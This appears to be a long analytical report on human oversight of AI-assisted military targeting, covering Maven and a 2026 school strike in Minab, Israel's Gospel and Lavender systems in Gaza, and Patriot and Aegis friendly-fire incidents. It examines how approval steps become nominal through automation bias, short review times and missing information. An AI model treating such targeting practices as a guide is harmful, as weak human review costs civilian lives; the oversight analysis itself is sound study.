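One published estimate does include the human decision. A senior targeting officer said in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, so 72 seconds is within the range he considered workable. By his estimate, Maven made him less than three times as fast, while the staffing comparison implies a hundredfold saving. The Air Force's battle-management trials showed a similar gap between the speed of the software and the speed of people using it.

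Average review time can also mislead, because staff need not spend the same time on every recommendation. If 20 reviewers had an hour for 1,000 recommendations and dismissed 900 weak ones in 10 seconds each, they would have ten and a half minutes for each of the remaining 100. This is sensible if weak recommendations are easy to recognize. But a false recommendation with a complete file and a precise location would pass the first check, and the reviewer might see no reason to spend the ten minutes looking for a fault.

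More reviewers would help. Giving each of 1,000 recommendations two separate ten-minute reviews within an hour would take 333 people, which is far more than 20 but only a sixth of the cell in Iraq. An armed force that used Maven to cut preparation and moved some of the freed staff to review could check much more and still have a smaller staff than before.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some counts reach 175. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

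Public evidence also shows that the building was recognisable as a school. It stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

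The account of what went wrong inside the US military comes mostly from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They say the targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. Targeting officials also relied on satellite images about seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

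Staff then fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes, the officials said. They also allege that some personnel at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

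Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame because people had maintained the outdated data. Their account is compatible with the allegation of overreliance, since one person can leave an old entry in a database and another can approve the target thinking the software would have caught it. The second mistake is an error of omission, because some Centcom staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance.

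The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams also did not review the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90%, according to people with direct knowledge, and Centcom's own team went from ten people to one. Their reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. The Los Angeles Times notes that such a review might still have missed the school. The outdated data, rushed schedule, missing review and reliance on Maven all coincided, so the available evidence cannot show how much difference any one of them made.

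The most important facts about AI's role are still not public: whether an algorithm or a person ranked the site for the first day, whether a language model wrote a legal justification for it, who approved it, and how long anyone looked at it. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.

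In October the Pentagon said it was still investigating the strike on a school in Iran, although officials had for months described the investigation as all but complete. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published on 2 November, sets out what legislators should ask about AI targeting and civilian protection. By 22 November the Pentagon had still not publicly named the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru.

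The latest public official finding comes from the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council's record. The duty to verify a target is the same whether a person or a program proposed it, so the finding does not depend on establishing what Maven did.

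### Does speed leave more time to check, or less?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, argues that AI tools sift large amounts of data in seconds, so leaders can make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that, with Maven, his operations centre took three minutes to make a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to fire.

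That is a 40- to 60-fold improvement, though it rests on one officer's estimate of how long the old process would have taken. It is also unclear how much of the three minutes the person spent judging the target. Leonguerrero said that systems able to fire without a human decision already exist and would save more time, but in this drill they could have saved three minutes at most.

Faster preparation can give a commander more time for judgment when a target is about to move. Suppose a missile launcher will drive away in 30 minutes. A two-hour process would miss it. If Maven prepares the target in 2 minutes and the artillery needs 5 to respond, the commander has up to 23 minutes to look for civilians or ask for another drone pass. But someone has to choose to use the time that way, and a staff that takes pride in finishing in three minutes may skip those checks.

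Unlike a mobile target, the school in Minab was at a fixed location, and the Guard base beside it had been there for years. The time pressure came not from Iran but from the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack, which officials say shortened the time for finalising targets. Planners wanted to strike many sites at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That explains why the missiles had to arrive on the same day, but not why nobody had rechecked the fixed sites in the months before.

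The argument for data fusion is stronger, and Minab partly supports it. The analyst's 2019 remarks were in a system that targeting staff did not see. A platform that combined them with the database entry could have shown a reviewer that the two disagreed. Maven combined more than 150 inputs, but apparently not these remarks. A fused picture can also look more complete than it is, because the screen does not show which sources are missing.

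General Dagvin Anderson, who leads US Africa Command, adds that adversaries will adopt AI in any case and that a force without it would be at a disadvantage. He also told CBS News that he finds the idea of AI taking over lethal decisions "ghoulish". His point about adversaries is a reason to adopt AI, but it is not a basis for deciding how many reviewers to employ or how fast to let them work.

Critics reply that human checks cannot keep up. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western armed forces cannot target at machine speed and keep their current form of human oversight. He notes that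 in British practice a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike may still divide an alliance or turn a local community against the force that carried it out. No fixed rule settles such matters, so they are hard to delegate to software and hard for a person to judge in 36 seconds.

The review-time calculation supports the critics if Maven ever runs at 1,000 recommendations an hour with a staff of 20. It supports them less at the confirmed pace in Iran, where a large enough staff could have spent several minutes on each target. According to the officials, reviewers at Minab had old pictures and a wrong database entry, and some thought the software had already checked for such problems. More review time alone might not have prevented that failure.

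Summers wants governments to redesign oversight rather than abandon AI targeting. He argues that they should agree in advance which judgments stay with people and use the same technology to improve the checking. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies, but the number it missed is not public.

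Whether such a function makes strikes safer depends on how people respond to it. Suppose that reviewers alone catch 60% of bad targets and the new function independently catches half. Together they would miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and catch 80%. But if reviewers came to trust the function and caught only 20% themselves, the two would miss 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% and catch 60%, the same as reviewers alone. These numbers are invented, but Centcom could measure the real ones by planting out-of-date entries in training exercises and counting how many the software and the reviewers each catch.

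## Gospel and Lavender in Gaza: how much an approval step controls

Nobody has published how long anyone looked at the Minab school before approving it as a target. Israeli intelligence officers who used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, in the war in Gaza have told journalists how they reviewed the results, including how long they took. Some said the approval step checked almost nothing. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In both versions people authorised the strikes, so both systems count as decision support, but the versions differ on how much that authorisation controlled.

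### One system for places, another for people

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites as targets. According to the defence think tank RUSI, it uses drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on people's movements that the IDF's targeting directorate gathers. An analyst then examines each recommendation, and an authorised officer has to approve it.

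*‘A mass assassination factory’*, a 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, sorts the targets Israel struck into four types: ordinary military sites, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are high-rises and public buildings, which the magazine's sources say the army hits so that civilians will put pressure on Hamas.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reports that the Lavender system gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a possible target.

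Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the probable method from a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The method, called positive-unlabelled learning, starts with data on people the military already considers militants. Software finds features these people share, then looks for them in everyone else. It has no matching set of people confirmed as civilians.

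A high score therefore means that a person's data resemble those of suspected militants. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander suggests features such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory may change phones and addresses simply to survive. Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender and could not establish which features it uses.

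For a suspected junior militant, the officers describe this sequence:

1. Lavender scores the population, and officers choose the threshold.
2. An officer checks a person who scored above it.
3. A tracking program called Where's Daddy? follows the person's phone and sends an alert when it reaches the family home.
4. A targeting officer marks the house, and staff compare the expected civilian deaths with the current limit.
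5. The air force bombs the house.

People make decisions at steps 1, 2 and 4. Most of the controversy concerns step 2.

### What the officers said and what the military replied

The claims about Lavender come from six intelligence officers who served in the war and spoke anonymously. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For suspected junior militants, the only identity check left was whether the person was a man, because the army assumed the armed wings had no women.

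One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20 seconds is his estimate of his own work on one class of target, although later coverage sometimes presents it as an average for all strikes.

The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war, which is about when the army reportedly approved the wider use of Lavender. Another said the tracking programs came to include everyone on the list a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. It is therefore unclear how many strikes followed a 20-second check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the IDF opens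 its systems to them.

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. Under its directives, analysts must verify each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The IDF (2024) published a longer account that June, last updated on 19 October 2026, describing both tools as data processing that supports intelligence analysts.

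The IDF's denial that any system makes predictions is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, which described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The IDF's statements about review are compatible with much of the testimony, because a directive can require an independent examination even if officers in a hurry only listen for a male voice. The two accounts contradict each other on civilian deaths. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant, while the IDF says it does not make such assessments by category.

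*Naza*, a later documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, adds soldiers' accounts of the army's methods. It won a special jury prize in Venice in September 2026. Abraham is a +972 journalist, so the film is not fully independent of the earlier investigations. The Washington Post conducted its own investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The IDF told the Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

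### What the 10% error rate measures

The error rate comes from the hand-checked sample, in which about one in ten of the people Lavender put forward had no affiliation with Hamas. Officers said the list reached 37,000 names at its peak, and 10% of that is 3,700 people. But the sample may not represent the list at its peak. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. A lower threshold includes people who resemble known militants less closely, so the share of errors should rise.

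Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 1,000 of them are civilians. Officers then lower the threshold and add another 10,000 people, including 4,000 civilians. Civilians now make up 25% of the list, but anyone relying on the original test still believes the figure is 10%. Finding the real error rate would have required a new sample each time the threshold moved.

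The result also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the list as a correct identification.

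Even a correct name could lead to the wrong person. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. No outside body has audited the 10% figure, and it could be too low for all of these reasons.

### When approval is nominal

Approval is nominal when the person who formally makes the decision lacks any one of three things: time to judge the case, information independent of the recommendation, or the freedom to refuse.

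On B.'s account, the check failed mainly because it gave him too little information. If Lavender had marked a civilian man, listening for a male voice could not reveal the mistake, however long B. spent on it. He could catch a wrong recommendation only if the name belonged to a woman. If women made up 10 of every 100 wrong names, he would catch those 10 errors and approve the other 90.

The checks were short largely because the army chose not to spend more time on them. Sixty 20-second checks a day take 20 minutes in total. Staff could have examined a name days before the person next went home, so they did not face the kind of deadline that an incoming missile imposes. Spending 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names would have occupied 100 analysts for about 15 eight-hour days. That is a large effort, but the IDF's targeting division had hundreds of staff. One officer defended the quick check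 by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

The officers also described limits on their freedom to refuse. They said they essentially had to treat Lavender's output as an order, and B. recalled superiors shouting at them to bring more targets. A source in the targeting division told +972 that the army judged its staff by how many targets they produced. Such pressure discourages people from looking for grounds to reject a target, even though it does not forbid them to reject one.

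Officers could have approved names without any automation bias. Even an officer as wary of a targeting system as the Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments might approve a name if the procedure required checking only that the person was male.

The later check on civilian harm could also lack independent information. Soldiers told the Washington Post about software that helped decide whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza, according to TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*. The software compared the number of active phones in the area with its estimated population and cleared the strike if less than 25% of the people seemed to be present. It did not account for children without phones, phones that were switched off or poor reception. If 400 of an area's 1,000 residents had stayed but only 240 had working phones, the software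 would have estimated that 24% were present and cleared the strike.

An officer's approval can be quick and still genuine if two analysts have already examined the raw intelligence and the officer only has to settle one point on which they disagree. Even a slow approval can be nominal if every document in the file comes from the same phone data. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* (2026) warns of commanders who remain "nominally in charge" while software sets more and more of the terms on which they decide.

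B. defended the system by saying that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His commanders could add that they exercised prior control by testing a sample and setting the threshold. But this control only sets the proportion of mistakes the army will accept. It makes nobody responsible for checking whether a particular man has been misidentified, although the laws of war presume that he is a civilian.

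### Records that would settle the question

A military could use its own records to find out whether approval was nominal. The most obvious figure is *r*, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. With *a* again standing for the system's accuracy and *d* for a reviewer's chance of catching its errors,

*d* ≤ *r* ÷ (1 − *a*),

because reviewers cannot catch more errors than the total number of recommendations they reject. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only 1%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors.

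A high rejection rate does not by itself show that reviewers are catching errors, since someone who rejected a tenth of the names at random would catch only about a tenth of the errors. To check whether they are, auditors would have to give a sample of approved and rejected names to analysts who could see the raw intelligence but not Lavender's score or the first decision.

Time logs are more useful if they show how long reviewers spent on each file. Spending 20 seconds on every file suggests routine approval, whereas spending 20 seconds on most files and half an hour on a few suggests that reviewers were deciding which ones needed attention. Access logs could show whether reviewers opened an intercepted call or a recent image before approving. To judge whether reviewers were free to refuse, investigators would need to know what happened after a rejection, such as whether a superior reversed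 it or counted it against the reviewer.

*Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, relays a claim by +972 that the army recorded as terrorists all the people whom the algorithm had flagged and a strike had killed. If so, the army could not learn its error rate from those records. TRT Haber also reports that by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks, and that no senior officer had faced trial. This is a second-hand account from an outlet openly hostile to Israel, so the figure needs confirmation.

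Such records could support either the IDF or its critics. Frequent, well-founded rejections would be strong evidence against the claim that officers were a rubber stamp. The IDF's reply to the Guardian describes directives and procedures but gives no rejection rates or review times.

### Was the harm due to the tool or the policy?

Lavender's design may cause some of the harm. In *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026), an interview about their study of Lavender, legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak argue that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law. The loose training labels and the unreliable link between a phone and its owner support their concern. The developers could remove civilian workers from the training data, drop features that displacement can cause, and require recent proof of who holds the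 phone. They could also show reviewers why a person received a high score. If these changes did not reduce the errors enough, the army could stop scoring people.

The other explanation is what commanders allowed. In earlier wars, according to the officers, the army attacked only senior militants in their homes. After 7 October 2023, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. The officers said it bombed junior members at home with unguided bombs, accepting the deaths of many relatives and neighbours. The IDF says most of its munitions were precision-guided and that it does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

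One officer described a hypothetical house with one militant and ten civilians inside. Extending that example shows how much this policy could matter. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the marked man and ten other people, and ten of the 100 marked men are civilians.

| Change | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 1,010 |
| Perfect identification, so ten strikes do not happen | 900 |
| Same identification errors, but no strike may kill more than one bystander | At most 110 |

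Perfect identification would save 110 lives, while the stricter limit would save at least 900, mainly by stopping strikes on full houses. B.'s testimony suggests that such limits worked in practice. When the army lowered the number of permitted deaths from 15 to five, he said, officers found it hard to attack because they could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. The army later raised the limit.

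The power targets also suggest that policy shaped the bombing. They made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets Israel struck in the first five days, according to IDF statements. People created this category years earlier, and the army bombed high-rises under it in 2014. A better algorithm would only have found more buildings that fit the category.

But the policy depended on a fast supply of targets. +972's sources said that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force ran out of targets with military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 Israel struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, up from about 136 a day in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while its AI-based targeting division produced 100 a day. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), Lavender's approach is not very different from what human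 analysts did before, only much faster. The analysts' slower pace had limited how many people the army could target under a permissive policy.

The design and the policy therefore made each other more dangerous, and fixing only one would leave much of the risk. More accurate software would not stop an officer from lowering the threshold to add names on a day with few targets. The army could require a senior commander to authorise and record any such change, and test a new sample before using the longer list. It could also stop adding names when reviewers fell behind. It would still need separate rules to limit civilian deaths, because correctly identifying a militant does not protect the family in his house.

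## Patriot and Aegis: air defence that can fire without a fresh human decision

Israeli officers could have examined a name from Lavender days before a strike, but the crew of a warship or missile battery may have less than a minute to respond to an attack. Militaries therefore adopted decision control for air and missile defence long before modern AI. The US Navy's Aegis system, which connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles, entered service in 1983. In 1984 the US Army fielded Patriot, which defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Both can fire without a person approving the particular shot.

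### How little time there is

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon. For an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the usual approximation gives a distance of

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometres.

A missile flying at 280 metres per second covers that distance in about 100 seconds, and one flying at 700 metres per second does so in 40. The crew has only part of that time, because the ship's own missile has to intercept the incoming one at a safe distance.

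Radar can often detect ballistic missiles from further away because they follow a high arc, but they are faster and harder to hit. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, writes that intercepting them is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in directly. He adds that a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together, could also overwhelm people. The US directive on autonomous weapons makes special provision for human-supervised defence against such attacks.

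### What the crew sets and what it can stop

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, which is an approval design, the computer helps with the engagement, but an operator must authorise the system to fire. In automatic mode, which is a veto design, the system fires at any tracked object that meets its criteria unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, has described the system as having automated operations with "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In the usual military terms, a person who can only override the system is on the loop rather than in it.

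In automatic mode, people exercise most of their control beforehand. Programmers write the criteria for classifying a track as hostile, and higher headquarters issue rules of engagement. The crew selects the mode, loads the codes for recognising friendly aircraft, and puts the launchers on standby or makes them ready. Once the system is running, the operators can stop an engagement, but Hawley says they have few other ways to influence the system's choices.

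Aegis crews can set more detailed conditions, known as doctrine statements, which may combine a track's speed, altitude, direction and identity. In semi-automatic operation, the system prepares an engagement and a person decides whether to fire. In a mode usually called Auto-Special, the system fires at tracks that meet the conditions unless someone stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis as a case study in how an organisation's policies affect automation bias.

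Both systems rely mainly on rules written by engineers, not on models trained on examples. Their accidents therefore show what can happen when people delegate firing to a machine and then have to supervise it, but they are weaker evidence about the particular errors of modern machine learning. Written rules also work poorly in unusual or ambiguous situations, a weakness Hawley calls brittleness.

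### Why the Army came to rely on automatic mode

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorised it to start, Safeguard did almost everything itself. This was reasonable in a nuclear war, because little else at that height would be mistaken for a warhead and people would accept high risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

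At first the Army told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley reports anecdotal accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war very confident in the system and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers and urged developers to be cautious with automatic mode, without success.

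### The three Patriot incidents of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the aircraft met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery also sent a signal to the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have answered with a code but did not, most likely because its power supply had failed without a cockpit warning.

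The battery had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF check that all coalition aircraft used.

The British summary states that the crew had about one minute to decide and launched the missile. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley gives a decision time of less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its users. Neither source explains the difference, but the two times may start from different moments.

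The fire mode is also uncertain. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but the term here means that the battery was working without its own links to headquarters. The crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, yet Hawley treats the shootdown as a result of relying on automatic operation. The US investigation found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

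Later in March, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board's report on Patriot (2005) says the battery was believed to be an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter and that the pilot attacked a radar in response. The battery did not fire, so the pilot made the only decision to release a weapon and, like the crew that shot down the Tornado, mistook a friend for a threat.

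**The F/A-18.** On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. Hawley's 2017 account gives this sequence:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.
2. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
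3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
5. As the interceptor approached the place where its target should have been, it switched on its own seeker and found White's aircraft.

The system released the missile only after a person had unknowingly removed the last barrier. The commanders had wanted a second look before each engagement, so they had in effect added an approval step to a system designed to fire unless a person vetoed it. The director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure, and gave that approval through an order that sounded like preparation.

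According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary instead says that two batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures, without giving details. On Hawley's account, the launch was a response to a missile that did not exist, so a better check of White's identity might not have prevented it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

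| Incident | Fire mode | How the system classified the track | Time to decide | Who released the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Disputed | Anti-radiation missile | About a minute (Ministry of Defence) or under 10 seconds (Hawley) | The Patriot crew, according to the British inquiry |
| F-16 | Not given in the public summary | Not given | Not given | The F-16 pilot |
| F/A-18 | Automatic for ballistic missiles | Ballistic missile, from a false track | Not given | The system, after the order to ready the launchers |

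### The Vincennes: a human decision based on misread data

People decided to fire when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The captain authorised two missiles less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

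The design of the ship's displays may have contributed. They gave the aircraft's altitude but did not directly show whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive numbers during a battle. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to support a theory that flaws in how military software is bought and developed contribute to accidents. If the theory is right, the crew's mistake was only part of the cause of the Vincennes shootdown.

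The Vincennes and Tornado cases show that leaving the decision to fire with a human does not by itself prevent error. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, and the Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification. A simple rule would not have prevented both errors either. A rule that allowed fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, which was climbing, but not the Tornado, which was coming in to land.

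### Why so many of Patriot's shots were wrong

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the chance of a Patriot shootdown on any one sortie was only about 0.005%.

Both figures are correct. If *N* is the number of friendly sorties, *q* is the chance of shooting down an aircraft on each one, and *M* is the number of enemy missiles engaged, then

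share of engagements that are wrong = *Nq* ÷ (*Nq* + *M*).

With 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, this gives 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or 18%. If Iraq had fired enough missiles for 400 engagements and nothing else had changed, the share would have been 2 ÷ 402, or about 0.5%. The engagement record would have looked excellent even though the system was just as dangerous to each friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's procedures a poor match for the war in Iraq. The system operated largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust the software, which would make sense in a heavy missile attack. But in this war there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. The board recommended more human oversight of major system actions, with changes to the software, displays and training.

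The board also criticised equipment outside Patriot. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Radar aircraft, Aegis ships and Patriot batteries did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". One recommendation was to give returning aircraft protected corridors, a form of prior control.

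The nine missile engagements are important evidence in Patriot's favour. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because there is often too little time to ask. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the war did not show how much harm the restriction might have done. The restriction was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

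### Vigilance, trust and training

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how the shootdowns had happened. He wanted to know how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The researchers read the inquiry reports, interviewed people and observed Patriot training and operations.

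Hawley concluded that nobody can reliably watch an automated system for long periods when nothing happens. An operator who has become inattentive must also work out what the system is doing before deciding whether to intervene. Neither ordering crews to concentrate harder nor giving them a stop button solves this.

The Army encouraged Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Operational tests had shown that the system could confuse one kind of track with another, but operator training did not cover this, so the crews had little reason to doubt a classification. Their automation bias came partly from following instructions, unlike that of a volunteer in an experiment who chooses to accept an AI's answer.

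Training relied on rote drills, and the Army's board of inquiry said Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Crews could therefore do well in drills without being ready for a friendly jet that the computer had labelled as a missile.

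Hawley recommends training crews on difficult cases, including surprises they have not been warned about, to help them learn when to trust the system. He argues that automation does not reduce the need for skill, because operators must understand how the system reaches its conclusions to know when to overrule it. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. A rule requiring human control may then achieve little more than putting "a warm body" at the console.

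For a test of new software in 2006, the Army added a larger team at battalion headquarters to take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van. This arrangement resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. But the crews in the test had completed their training without reaching the required performance, and shootings of friendly forces, or conditions that could lead to them, were still too frequent. The poor training also made it hard to tell whether the new team helped.

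By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight and taught trainees how to question its classifications. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still left their posts before they were fully proficient. Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. The Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust, which makes his explanation more credible. But two shootdowns with many causes cannot show how much each cause mattered. The British inquiry found, for example, that Patriot would not have classified the Tornado as a missile if the aircraft's IFF had worked, and the same poorly prepared crew would then have had no reason to fire.

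### Friendly fire reported in 2025 and 2026

Some of the same failures appeared on an Aegis ship two decades later. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed a second jet by one or two aircraft lengths. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which blamed a series of mistakes that night and a longer pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

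The ships' data network had been down for about three hours that evening, and their IFF equipment had been faulty for weeks. People on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. They had the two jets marked as "unknown", and someone misidentified at least one of them as an anti-ship missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships in the area, so a missile was plausible.

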